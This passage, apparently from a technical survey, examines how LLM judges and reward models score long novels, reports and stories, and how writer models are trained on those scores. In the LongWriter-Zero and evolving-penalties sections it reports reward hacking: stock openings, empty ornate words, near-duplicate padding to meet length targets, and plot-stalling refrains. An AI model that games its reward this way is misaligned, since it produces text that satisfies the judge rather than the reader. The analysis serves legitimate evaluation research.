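Yang and Jin compared the procedures on LongStoryEval, their collection of 600 novels published between 2024 and January 2025, the longest of which has 397,000 tokens. The reference scores come from Goodreads, a website where readers rate books from one to five stars, and the collection includes about 340,000 reviews. Yang and Jin set aside 150 novels for testing. The general models they tested were all trained on data from before 2024, which could not have included the books or their reviews.

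Each judge scored eight aspects, such as plot, characters and writing, and gave an overall score. The table shows the Kendall correlation, multiplied by 100, between the overall scores and the readers' average ratings.

| Judge | One pass (subset) | Averaging | Updating | Summarizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.5 | 15.2 | 10.9 | 13.4 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 4.8 | 15.1 | 11.6 | 14.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | – | 12.3 | 9.3 | 9.7 |
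| Llama 3.1 70B | – | 13.8 | 9.9 | 13.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | – | 11.6 | 6.7 | 12.4 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | – | 9.0 | 4.2 | 8.3 |
| NovelCritique 8B | – | – | – | 27.7 |

All of these correlations are weak. Without ties, 15.2 means that the judge gives the higher score to the better-rated novel in 57.6 per cent of pairs, and 27.7 means 63.9 per cent. For a judge that guesses, the standard deviation of Kendall's tau over $n$ books is

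$$\sqrt{\frac{2(2n+5)}{9n(n-1)}}$$

which is 0.055 for 150 books, or 5.5 on the table's scale. GPT-4o's result in one pass is therefore compatible with guessing, and its 1.8-point advantage for averaging over summarizing could easily be due to chance. The evidence against updating is somewhat better, since it did worse than both averaging and summarizing with all six general models.

The one-pass results cover only novels that fit in a 128,000-token context window, so they aren't strictly comparable with the others. Yang and Jin found that the reviews from these runs were often generic. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may do much better with a whole novel.

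Updating the verdict after each chapter may do worse because early judgements persist. Models that rated the first chapters favourably tended to remain positive even when later chapters had problems, and those that rated them unfavourably tended to remain negative. The judge also has to understand the new chapter while deciding how it changes the verdict, which was especially hard for the weaker models.

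Summarizing was much cheaper. Five evaluations of the test set with GPT-4o cost $94, compared with $416 for averaging and $499 for updating, because the model reads each book only once and then reuses the summary. That is about $0.63 per novel instead of $2.77 or $3.33. (The published token counts seem too low. They give 11.5 million input tokens for averaging, but reading 150 novels of average length even once takes about 18 million.)

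Yang and Jin also suggest saving money by having GPT-4o-mini write the summaries, because they saw no significant decline in performance. But the correlation fell from 13.4 to 10.1 with GPT-4o as the judge and from 14.4 to 10.8 with DeepSeek. Both drops could be noise, but they are larger than the gaps between averaging and summarizing for the same two judges. Replacing the overall summary with a summary of every chapter raised the correlations slightly, to 14.9 and 15.1.

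### What NovelCritique learned

Yang and Jin trained Llama 3.1 8B on 176,000 reviews of the other 450 novels to create NovelCritique, which judges summaries. Training raised the model's correlation from 12.4 to 27.7 using the same judging procedure.

The researchers corrected the training data for two biases. Readers with moderate opinions are less likely to write reviews, so they selected reviews whose star ratings matched each book's actual distribution of ratings. They also adjusted for strict and lenient reviewers by replacing each rating $S$ with

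$$S' = \frac{S-\mu_u}{\sigma_u}\,\sigma_{\text{plat}} + \mu_{\text{plat}}$$

where $\mu_u$ and $\sigma_u$ are the mean and standard deviation of the reviewer's own ratings, and the other two are the corresponding values for the whole site. Suppose a strict reader gives 3 stars on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the site's mean is 4 and its standard deviation is 0.4, this reader's 4-star rating becomes 4.8.

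*Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey of the field, takes the result as a sign that suitable training data may matter more than model size. But the training also taught NovelCritique what Goodreads users like, while GPT-4o received only definitions of the criteria, so the comparison doesn't show that the smaller model understands novels better.

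It shows even less about coherence, because readers rate how much they like a book and may rate a novel with plot holes above a consistent one. For the same reason, the general models' low correlations with reader ratings don't show that they failed to detect incoherence. NovelCritique also never receives the full text, so it can't detect a contradiction that the summary leaves out.

### Judging one passage or the whole report

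LongStoryEval doesn't show which faults each procedure catches. *Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) studies this using the output of research agents, which search for sources and write reports on what they find. Its benchmark, REFLECT, has 472 pairs, each an original and a copy in which a language model has introduced one local fault. The fault is in the final report in 200 pairs and in the record of the agent's reasoning and searches in the other 272. Two annotators checked every pair.

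The judge scores the two versions separately and is right only if the original gets the higher score. With a rubric and the whole report, GPT-5.3-Codex did best of the 14 judges, at 47.5 per cent. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 35.0 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 32.5 per cent. Ties count as errors, so a result below 50 per cent doesn't mean the judge usually preferred the flawed report. Qwen3-32B scored zero on faults in reasoning, which almost certainly means it gave both versions the same score nearly every time.

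Some of the faults are also tiny. In one example, the only change to a report is from "admits" to "admit". A judge that gives both versions the same overall grade isn't making a serious mistake.

The researchers then tested four judges on the relevant passage as well as the whole report. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each judge got right.

| Judge | Whole report, no rubric | Passage, no rubric | Whole report, rubric | Passage, rubric |
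|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 10.5 | 25.4 | 14.5 | 34.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 14.5 | 37.6 | 39.5 | 45.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.0 | 34.8 | 38.0 | 55.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.5 | 23.2 | 32.5 | 56.9 |

Judging the passage was more accurate in every case. Rubrics also helped, partly because an average of several scores can take more values than a single whole-number score, so there are fewer ties.

However, the test selects the altered passage for the judge. Someone grading a new report wouldn't know where the fault was and would have to score every passage. Suppose a report has 20 passages, a fault costs one of them a point, and each passage's score varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.5. Comparing the altered passage's score with the original's identifies the faulty version about 92 per cent of the time. Comparing the average scores of all 20 passages does so only about 62 per cent of the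 time, because the fault changes the average by 0.05. The gains in the table therefore overstate what splitting a report and averaging the scores would achieve.

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better on some context-dependent faults when they judged the whole report, including drift away from the question and agents summarizing their findings without noticing what is missing. This makes sense for drift, since a paragraph on the wrong topic can be excellent when read alone. Judging passage by passage worked better for catching missing evidence, poor expression and incomplete coverage. But these results rest on only two judges and about 30 to 40 pairs per fault, and they differ from the claim in the paper's introduction that fine-grained judging helps most with large structural failures.

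REFLECT provides little evidence about contradictions between distant sections. It has 29 pairs with incoherent reports, and GPT-OSS-120B scored highest on them, at 65.5 per cent. In the published example, the edit reverses a recommendation about when to use each of two traffic models. An expert could spot the error from the edited sentence alone.

### Combining several levels

If passages and whole documents reveal different faults, a judge could score both. Ho, Aluru and colleagues (2026), in *From Personas to Plot*, do this for stories of up to about 60,000 words. Two small models, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, assess the whole story, five random sections and five random sentences. The final score averages the three levels:

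$$R = \frac{R_{\text{story}} + R_{\text{section}} + R_{\text{sentence}}}{3}$$

A fault that lowers the whole-story score by 30 points out of 100 therefore lowers the final score by 10, unless it also affects the other two levels. Five sentences get as much weight as the whole plot, even though the story may have nearly 3,000 sentences.

The judges also listed about as many faults in long stories as in short ones. Stories that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote from a single prompt received an average of 208 comments at 20 pages and 201 at 100 pages. Sampling explains part of this, because the judges look at five sections and five sentences whatever the story's length. But one might expect comments on the whole story to increase with length, so the judges may also have stopped listing faults early, as they did in the studies of translations and long stories.

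Ho and colleagues checked a sample of the judges' comments without knowing which system had written each story. They agreed with 82.5 per cent of the comments from GPT-5.4 mini and 85 per cent of those from Haiku. This suggests that most comments were reasonable, but it doesn't show how many faults the judges missed.

Another option is to keep the full text available and narrow the task. Wan and Chen did this when they had their judge report only contradictions whose later passage fell in the final 10,000 words. To cover a whole story of 100,000 words, one could repeat the check for each stretch of 10,000, always including everything before it. Each contradiction would then belong to exactly one stretch, the one with the later passage. The judge would process

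$$10{,}000 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 10) = 550{,}000$$

words, 5.5 times as many as in one pass. The cost need not rise that much, because providers often charge less for input they have recently processed. In Wan and Chen's writing experiments, such input cost about a thirtieth of the normal price.

### Extracting claims and comparing them

Some newer judges reduce a document to its claims instead of a general summary. Li and colleagues' checker, for example, compares suspicious passages in pairs. This puts two passages from opposite ends of a story side by side, so the judge doesn't have to retrieve one while processing the other.

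The method fails if the extraction step misses either passage. If it finds each one independently with a probability of 0.8, both reach the comparison only 64 per cent of the time. Extracting too many claims is also a problem, because the number of pairs to compare grows quickly with the number of claims.

The method used to compare statements also affects accuracy. *LegalWiz* tested three detectors of what it calls self-contradictions in legal documents: a natural-language-inference model, an LLM judge and a hybrid of the two. The inference model, which classifies whether one statement follows from or contradicts another, found 81.6 per cent of the contradictions, but only 37.3 per cent of its reports were correct. The LLM judge found 76.3 per cent, and 74.4 per cent of its reports were correct. At these rates, the inference model would produce about 137 false reports for every 100 real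 contradictions, and the LLM judge about 26.

CompareDR provides the best evidence that comparing claims improves a verdict. Its evaluator did much better on controlled revisions than scoring the two versions separately, but it also needed criteria that human reviewers had prepared for each task.

Counts of contradictions depend heavily on the model that does the checking. Li and colleagues used o4-mini, as did a later study, *ConWriter* (2026), which scored its own stories with their checker. Wan and Chen used DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They tested a story-writing system called DOME, which Li and colleagues also tested. With o4-mini as the judge, the count for DOME's stories was 1.0 errors per 10,000 words. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the same counting rule, it was 6.9 or 9.6, depending on which model wrote the stories. Differences between the writing models may explain some of this gap, but such counts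 are safe to compare only when the same judge produced them.

### Letting the judge search the document

A judge could also start from a summary and look up the original text when it needs an exact statement. ProReviewer, which investigates research papers step by step, works in a similar way, but it caught only slightly more planted flaws than the next-best system.

Wan and Chen provide a clearer test of searching, although their system writes stories rather than judging them. It keeps structured notes on characters, past events and unresolved plot threads, and the model can also open any earlier chapter or search for words in it. Writing and judging pose a similar problem, since both require comparing new text with something stated long before. The table shows results for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on stories of 20,000 words.

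| Version | Contradictions per 10,000 words | Reads and searches per story |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and lookup tools | 8.4 | 31 |
| Lookup tools only | 9.4 | 53 |
| Notes only | 9.8 | – |
| Rolling summary | 10.9 | – |

Without the lookup tools, errors increased most in factual details and timelines, where exact wording matters. This version also couldn't correct earlier chapters, so the benefit of the tools can't be attributed to searching alone. Without the notes, the stories had more unresolved plot threads.

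The full system cost $0.31 per story and the rolling summary $0.36. The full system used almost four times as many input tokens, but most of them were cheap repeated input. These prices include writing the story, so they don't show what a searching judge would cost.

A model given search tools may not use them. GPT-5.6 Luna rarely searched and relied mainly on its notes. A judge also has to know what to search for. A search for "traffic" and "30 per cent" would lead the judge from section 7 of the congestion report to section 2, because both use the same words. If section 7 gave only the number of buses, the judge would first have to work out which forecast that number implied.

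### Which procedure suits which fault

The table matches faults to procedures. The tests above support passage-level judging for local faults and claim comparison for contradictions. The other rows are based mainly on the information each procedure preserves.

| Fault | Suitable procedure | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Poor prose or missing evidence in one passage | Judge passages separately | Averaging hides a single serious fault |
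| Conflicting facts in distant sections | Compare extracted claims, or check one stretch at a time with all the earlier text | The judge misses implied conflicts or reports false ones |
| Sections in the wrong order | One pass, or a summary that keeps the order | The judge sees the order but gives it no weight |
| Conclusion that doesn't follow from the evidence | One pass, with instructions to trace each step | A summary used instead may repair the argument |
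| Drift from the question, or too little space for the main point | One pass | The judge rewards broad coverage |
| Plot thread or question left unresolved | Notes on open points, checked at the end | The notes omit the point |

Summarizing a document is a poor way to detect faults of proportion unless the summary records how much space each topic takes up. The chemistry response that spent about 1 per cent of its length on the user's problem could look well balanced in a summary that gave every topic one sentence.

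For the congestion report, an evaluator could extract every figure along with its section, group the figures that describe the same quantity, and have the judge check each group against the original text. That would put the 12 and 30 per cent forecasts next to each other with little extra work. The judge would still have to decide how much the conflict should lower the grade, and averaging scores over nine sections would make that penalty far too small.

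## Training reward models on long inputs, and writers on their scores

Splitting or summarising a long document works around a judge's limits. Developers can also try to remove those limits by training the judge on long inputs. This is worth trying because they often use a judge's scores to train another model to write.

### Judges of answers to questions about long sources

*LongRM*, by Tang and colleagues, is the most direct attempt to train reward models on long inputs, but its models judge answers against long source texts rather than judging long documents themselves. Its benchmark, Long-RewardBench, has 1,000 pairs of responses and 900 sets of two to four responses to rank. To get worse responses, the researchers had a model answer after they removed relevant passages from the source, cut it short or added distracting text. A judge therefore mostly has to notice when an answer lacks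 support in the source.

In a preliminary study of four generative models, most chose well between two answers when the source was under 1,000 tokens, but all four fell below 50 per cent accuracy at 4,000 tokens. The study covered only two types of question, so it does not establish a general threshold. In the main results, three of the same four models scored between 53.9 and 74.9 per cent at 4,000 tokens. The table shows accuracy on pairs, in per cent, by source length.

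| Model | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 57.9 | 49.0 | 57.5 | 56.5 | 64.7 | 80.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 61.4 | 57.1 | 59.6 | 64.2 | 69.8 | 80.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.9 | 59.7 | 44.5 | 32.8 | 45.7 | 36.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 44.0 | 13.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Con-J before LongRM training | 65.4 | 55.0 | 27.4 | 16.8 | 19.0 | 0.8 |
| Con-J after LongRM training | 65.4 | 55.4 | 54.8 | 48.2 | 52.6 | 73.9 |
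| Qwen3-8B before LongRM training | 53.9 | 48.2 | 34.9 | 23.4 | 44.8 | 25.2 |
| Qwen3-8B after LongRM training | 60.3 | 51.8 | 55.5 | 53.3 | 64.7 | 87.0 |

A judge that guesses should get about half the pairs right, so guessing can't explain a score of zero. Tang and colleagues give one point for a right choice and none for a wrong one. They set no separate rule for unusable output, but they attribute the scores below chance to responses in the wrong format. If a judge gives a usable verdict on a share $v$ of the pairs and is right on a share $a$ of those, it scores $va$. Con-J, whose window was built for 32,000 tokens, scored 0.8 per cent at 128,000. A guessing judge would get that score if only 1.6 per cent of its verdicts were usable.

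The effect of format is even clearer in another model, Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B. It picked the better response in about 56 per cent of pairs, but scored zero on 300 items that presented the same choice as a ranking of two responses.

The columns also don't isolate the effect of length, because each has a different mix of tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-72B both did best at 128,000 tokens, so the longest items are probably easier in some other way.

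### Padding short judgments to full length

Tang and colleagues tried two standard ways of extending Con-J's context window from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, but neither solved the problem. The first, YaRN, rescales the position encoding without any training. In the simplest version of this idea, the model divides every position by four, so token 128,000 counts as token 32,000 and stays within the trained range. The second was fine-tuning on long inputs. Both helped somewhat with long sources, but accuracy on the short texts in RewardBench fell considerably, and at 128,000 tokens the models developed a strong bias related to length.

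To label training data for LongRM, Tang and colleagues pick out the passages that matter and have a strong model judge the answer from those alone. Even strong models judge unreliably at 128,000 tokens, so training on their verdicts at that length would pass on their mistakes. After the judging, the researchers put the discarded text back until the input reaches its full length. The model being trained receives the long input but learns from the verdict on the short one.

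The second stage trains the model to make its verdict and explanation agree. Several strong models score each answer separately and explain their scores. An explanation that fits the majority verdict becomes the preferred output $J_w$, and explanations from outvoted judgments become the rejected outputs $J_l$. The loss resembles the Bradley-Terry loss, but it compares the probabilities of written judgments instead of two scores:

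$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|J_w|}\log \pi(J_w) - \frac{\beta}{V|J_l|}\sum_{j=1}^{V}\log \pi(J_l^{(j)}) - \gamma\right)$$

Here $\pi(J)$ is the probability the model assigns to a judgment, $|J|$ is its length in tokens, and $V$ is the number of rejected judgments (two). The constant $\beta$ sets the scale, and $\gamma$ is the margin by which the preferred judgment should lead. Dividing by length matters because a longer text nearly always has a lower total probability.

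Qwen3-8B's average on the whole benchmark rose from 31.3 to 38.6 after the first stage and to 43.9 after the second. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 40.9. Tang and colleagues put the random level at 37.5, which follows if a ranking counts as right only when every response is in its proper place:

$$\frac{1{,}000 \times 50 + 300 \times (50 + 16.7 + 4.2)}{1{,}900} \approx 37.5$$

But an appendix to the paper defines the ranking score as the share of positions filled correctly. By that definition, random guessing scores 33.3 per cent with three responses and 25 per cent with four, and the random baseline rises to 43.4 per cent. The trained model would then score barely above chance overall.

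The pairs avoid this ambiguity. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on them, weighted by the number of items in each task, rose from about 41 to 61 per cent after training. Guessing in the right format would score only 50 per cent, so the training also improved the model's judgment. But the improvement was uneven, and the trained model scored only 52 to 56 per cent on inputs of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, the range that includes most long reports. Qwen2.5-72B scored about 63 per cent on all the pairs without this training.

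Two scalar models did better on the full benchmark than any of the generative ones. Before Tang and colleagues trained them on long inputs, GRM-Llama3-8B averaged 47.6 and Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B averaged 50.1. Training added only two or three points. A scalar model always returns a number, so it can't lose points for format. Much of the generative models' apparent inability to judge long inputs was probably a failure to write a usable verdict.

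The researchers used a trained Con-J to choose between two answers to each of 4,000 questions about long texts, then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the chosen answers. Llama's average score on LongBench-E, a test of long-text comprehension, rose from 34.97 to 35.90. Fine-tuning on answers chosen by the original Con-J lowered it to 34.56. These differences are small, and LongBench-E does not measure how well a model writes long texts.

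The padding method could also work for some faults in long documents. A strong model given only sections 2 and 7 of the congestion report can easily detect that their forecasts conflict, and its verdict could serve as the label for the full report. This works because the other seven sections don't affect whether those two conflict. It wouldn't work for the order of sections or the balance between topics, because a model can't reliably judge either from an excerpt.

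### Preference pairs of different lengths

Huang and colleagues trained reward models on long responses. They collected texts, had a model write an instruction for each text to answer, and used their benchmark's pipeline to produce 30,000 preference pairs. They split the pairs into four groups by length, fine-tuned scalar and generative models on each group, and tested them all on *Long-form RewardBench*. The scalar models' accuracy hardly changed with the length of the training texts. The generative models tended to do better after training on longer texts.

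Huang and colleagues conclude that scalar models generalize well to longer texts, which would let developers train on short pairs, which are cheaper. But a model that scored only the quality of individual passages would get the same result, because it can learn everything it uses from short texts. The test can't separate the two explanations because its labels come from the same pipeline as the training pairs, and a scorer can learn to recognize a stronger writer's style at any length.

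The generative models' improvement also has two possible causes. Longer training texts may have taught them to judge long responses, or only to produce a valid verdict after a long prompt, as in *LongRM*. Training at several lengths on pairs that differ only in a distant contradiction would reveal more about global coherence.

### Picking the best of 16 drafts

Small blind spots in a judge can become large ones when a writer model learns from the judge's scores. Suppose that a writer produces many drafts of a report. Each draft has a local quality $L$ (the standard of its passages) and a global quality $G$ (how well the whole fits together). Both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The judge notices both but gives global quality only a fifth of the weight:

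$$S = L + 0.2\,G$$

Someone now generates 16 drafts and keeps the one with the highest score. On average, the highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution lies 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. If $\rho$ is the correlation between $L$ and $G$ among the drafts, the average changes in the two qualities are

$$\Delta_L = 1.77\,\frac{1 + 0.2\rho}{\sqrt{1.04 + 0.4\rho}}, \qquad \Delta_G = 1.77\,\frac{0.2 + \rho}{\sqrt{1.04 + 0.4\rho}}$$

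| Correlation of L and G | Change in L | Change in G |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +1.74 | +1.11 |
| 0 | +1.73 | +0.35 |
| −0.2 | +1.73 | 0 |
| −0.5 | +1.73 | −0.58 |

Local quality improves by almost the same amount in every row. Global quality can rise, stay the same or fall, even though higher global quality always raises a draft's score. Its weight in the score is 0.2, so it falls whenever its correlation with local quality is below −0.2. Generating more drafts then lowers it further. With 100 drafts and a correlation of −0.5, global quality drops by 0.82.

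Among a single writer's drafts, those that read better line by line may tend to be less consistent across chapters. A story full of names, dates and places may read better, but each detail is one more thing that a later chapter can contradict.

Testing the judge against experts might not reveal the problem. If experts weigh the two qualities equally, and the qualities have a correlation of 0.5 across texts by many writers, this judge agrees with the experts on 88 per cent of pairs. Among drafts where the correlation is −0.5, it still agrees on 73 per cent, even though choosing the drafts it prefers lowers global quality.

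*StoryAlign* (2026), a real counterpart to the invented example, trains reward models for stories and uses them to pick the best of 16. The selected stories scored higher under a separate evaluation method than those chosen by other reward models. The study also tests how well its reward models recognize coherence, separately from creativity, characterization, fluency and relevance. A version trained without one source of data was right on 82.3 per cent of the coherence items, against 73.9 per cent overall. That suggests a much larger weight on coherence than in the invented example, at least for short stories. But the selected stories' higher overall score doesn't show whether they are more coherent, since the overall score also rises in the worst row of the table.

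### LongWriter-Zero

Reinforcement learning repeats this kind of selection many times and changes the writer after each round. Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *LongWriter-Zero*, trained Qwen2.5-32B this way to write texts of up to 14,000 tokens. They used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the writer produces several outputs for the same prompt and each output $i$ gets an advantage

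$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If polished but inconsistent drafts outscore plainer, consistent ones, the writer will produce more of them, and the next round will start from there.

Three rewards contribute equally to the advantage. The first is for matching the requested length. If a prompt calls for 2,700 to 3,300 words, a text in that range earns 1, and a text of 1,350 words earns 0.5. The second comes from a scalar reward model, built on Qwen2.5-72B and trained on human preferences, which is meant to capture fluency, coherence and helpfulness together. The third checks that the output has one planning section followed by one answer, and penalizes repetition.

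The writer improved on every overall measure Wu and colleagues used. It scored 8.69 out of 10 on WritingBench, compared with 8.55 for DeepSeek-R1. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, it won at least 62 per cent of comparisons against each of six strong models. Three human annotators also preferred it to two of those models, though they called more ties.

None of these tests measured global coherence separately. The instructions for GPT-4.1 cover relevance, completeness, writing quality, creativity, detail and tone, but not contradictions. Progress during training was tracked on Arena-Write, where only 40 per cent of the prompts call for more than 2,000 words. The judge there was Qwen2.5-72B, which is also the base model of the writing reward model.

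The choice of judge made a large difference to the measured gain from planning. In versions without extra pretraining, training the model to plan before writing raised its Arena-Write rating from 668 to 1,221, a gap that implies winning about 96 per cent of direct comparisons. On WritingBench, which uses a different judge, the same change raised the score from 8.04 to 8.12. These figures can't show whether planning helped long texts hold together, though it ought to.

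Wu and colleagues report that the writer exploited its rewards. It learned stock openings such as "Early morning" because the writing reward model scored them highly, and it added sophisticated-sounding words that served no purpose. It also repeated passages with slight changes to reach the required length, despite the penalty for repetition. Each habit improves a local cue or raises the word count without improving the argument or the plot.

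One of the published examples contradicts itself. The prompt asks for a 400-word ghost story with clear logic. In the opening paragraph, the narrator remembers childhood evenings in a rocking chair while the mother hummed lullabies, but we learn in the next paragraph that the mother died giving birth to the narrator. The model's plan included both the death in childbirth and a check for logical inconsistencies. A single story doesn't show how common such errors are, but this one is shorter than a page, and the researchers chose it as a showcase.

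### POLARIS

Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026), in *POLARIS*, replaced the trained reward model with an LLM judge. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on 1,388 prompts, each paired with a human-written story of at most 4,000 words. For each prompt, the model wrote five stories, and the human story joined the group as a sixth, high-scoring example. Gemini 3 Flash scored them all with a detailed rubric:

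$$s = P - N + B - D$$

$P$ awards up to 100 points for qualities of the whole story, such as its narrative arc and the depth of its characters. $N$ deducts up to 151 points for ten kinds of fault, including incoherence, structural drift and clichés. $B$ and $D$ are small bonuses and penalties for anything else. The reward therefore explicitly includes global coherence, unlike the one in *LongWriter-Zero*.

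The researchers had to correct two side effects of the rubric. Shorter stories contain fewer sentences that can lose points, so their scores were inflated. The reward therefore includes a factor that scales with the square root of the story's length, and a story half as long as requested keeps about 71 per cent of its reward. Models trained toward the rubric's positive qualities also began to write purple prose, so the researchers added a deduction for it.

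The tests used a different judge from training, GPT-5.4, and added a second rubric, EQ-Bench Longform, to the paper's own. The scores for stories of 8,000 to 12,000 words are the most interesting, because no training story was longer than 4,000 words.

| Writer | POLARIS rubric, all lengths | POLARIS rubric, 8,000–12,000 words | EQ-Bench, all lengths | EQ-Bench, 8,000–12,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
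| Qwen3.5-9B | 18.5 | −11.8 | 42.6 | 30.3 |
| Trained without human stories | 49.7 | 37.7 | 58.2 | 51.6 |
| Trained with human stories | 52.1 | 44.1 | 59.8 | 54.3 |
| Human authors | 68.7 | 71.4 | 74.2 | 77.1 |

These gains are large, and they also appear with a different judge and with a different rubric, so it is unlikely that the writer merely learned what Gemini 3 Flash scores highly. However, two language models can miss the same flaws, as Rajendhran and colleagues acknowledge.

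Their human study is a more independent check. Two annotators rated 60 texts, including stories, without knowing which model had written them. The trained model beat the original in 67.5 per cent of comparisons, with a 95 per cent interval from 55 to 80. However, the annotators repeatedly noted contradictory details and confusing transitions, and they found the prose too heavy despite the deduction for it. One annotator complained of logical incoherence throughout a story about a hacker on a first date, but the automatic judge gave the story 15 out of 20 for coherence. On this evidence, training made the texts better overall, but their consistency was still weak. The comments don't show whether consistency improved or declined during training.

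Rajendhran and colleagues also tested LongWriter-Zero on their own prompts. It came last of 15 in pairwise comparisons, below even the untrained Qwen3.5-9B. They report that its texts were highly repetitive and far longer than requested. The test used only stories, and most of its competitors are newer, so a lower rank was to be expected. The repetition is harder to excuse because Wu and colleagues had tried to suppress it with a penalty.

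### Rewards that go wrong over the whole story

Some habits that writers learn show up only across a whole text. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a method that adds penalties while a story-writing model is being trained. A penalty added at step 90 is for repeating a line from the prompt as a refrain instead of developing the story. Another, added at step 100, penalizes abandoning the premise to narrate how the hero builds a worldwide movement over several decades. One added at step 180 penalizes piling revelation on revelation, which adds words without advancing the plot.

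A single revelation or the founding of a movement can be a good scene on its own. The fault is in how the scenes combine, so a judge that scores passages would miss it or even reward it. Among published training runs, these cases are the closest to the last row of the best-of-16 table. They don't show how often such stories appeared or how much the penalties helped with coherence.

Mechanical measures, such as counts of repeated phrases, don't depend on any judge's taste, though a story with no repeated phrases can still contradict itself. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) counts repeated phrases in stories by Qwen3-4B. The repetition score rose from 11.51 to 13.58 after training with one kind of rubric reward, but fell to 7.52 with the study's own method, which introduces criteria gradually and compares texts in pairs. Whether training increases repetition evidently depends on the design of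 the reward. Some models that learned from their own verdicts also began to insert stray non-English tokens into their stories.

Other projects try to make the reward harder to exploit. *R2-Write* (2026) has a judge use a rubric to compare each text with a high-quality reference. It also rewards the writer for useful reflection and revision during planning, but only if the finished text has earned a positive reward. Without that condition, a writer could be rewarded for impressive planning that led to a poor text. *Writer-R1* (2026) generates a rubric for each task and uses it both to guide the writer and to calculate the reward. This gives the writer a clear target, but if the rubric omits a fault, neither the guidance nor the reward will cover it.

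### Rewarding consistency directly

Wan and Chen also trained a writer, Qwen3.5-4B, with a reward that includes a separate consistency judge. The judge scores one new chapter at a time against the earlier ones. It must first report whether the chapter contains an explicit factual contradiction, meaning two claims that can't both be true. Lies, disputed testimony, dreams, figures of speech and established supernatural rules don't count. The judge also ignores repetitive prose and slow pacing, which a second judge scores as part of quality, and it can't penalize the new chapter for a mistake that only an earlier one contains.

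In terms of the best-of-16 example, this design scores part of $G$ separately, so that good prose can't hide a contradiction in a single overall score. It also limits each check to one chapter, which suits judges that stop listing faults when a text gets long. The total reward still trades the separate score off against quality, and the score's usefulness depends on how reliably the judge finds contradictions. The judge is set up to save money by returning a score without quoting its evidence, so it is hard to check whether a low score was deserved.

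Wan and Chen tested the trained writer on 20 prompts for stories of 10,000 words, a tenth of the greatest length they tested elsewhere. It appears that no one has published a training run in which people counted contradictions in long texts before and after training, which would be the most direct test of whether such a reward works. Even a perfect version of this judge would miss some inconsistencies, because it looks for explicit contradictions. It wouldn't catch a writer that calculated the number of buses from a rejected traffic forecast without mentioning the forecast again.
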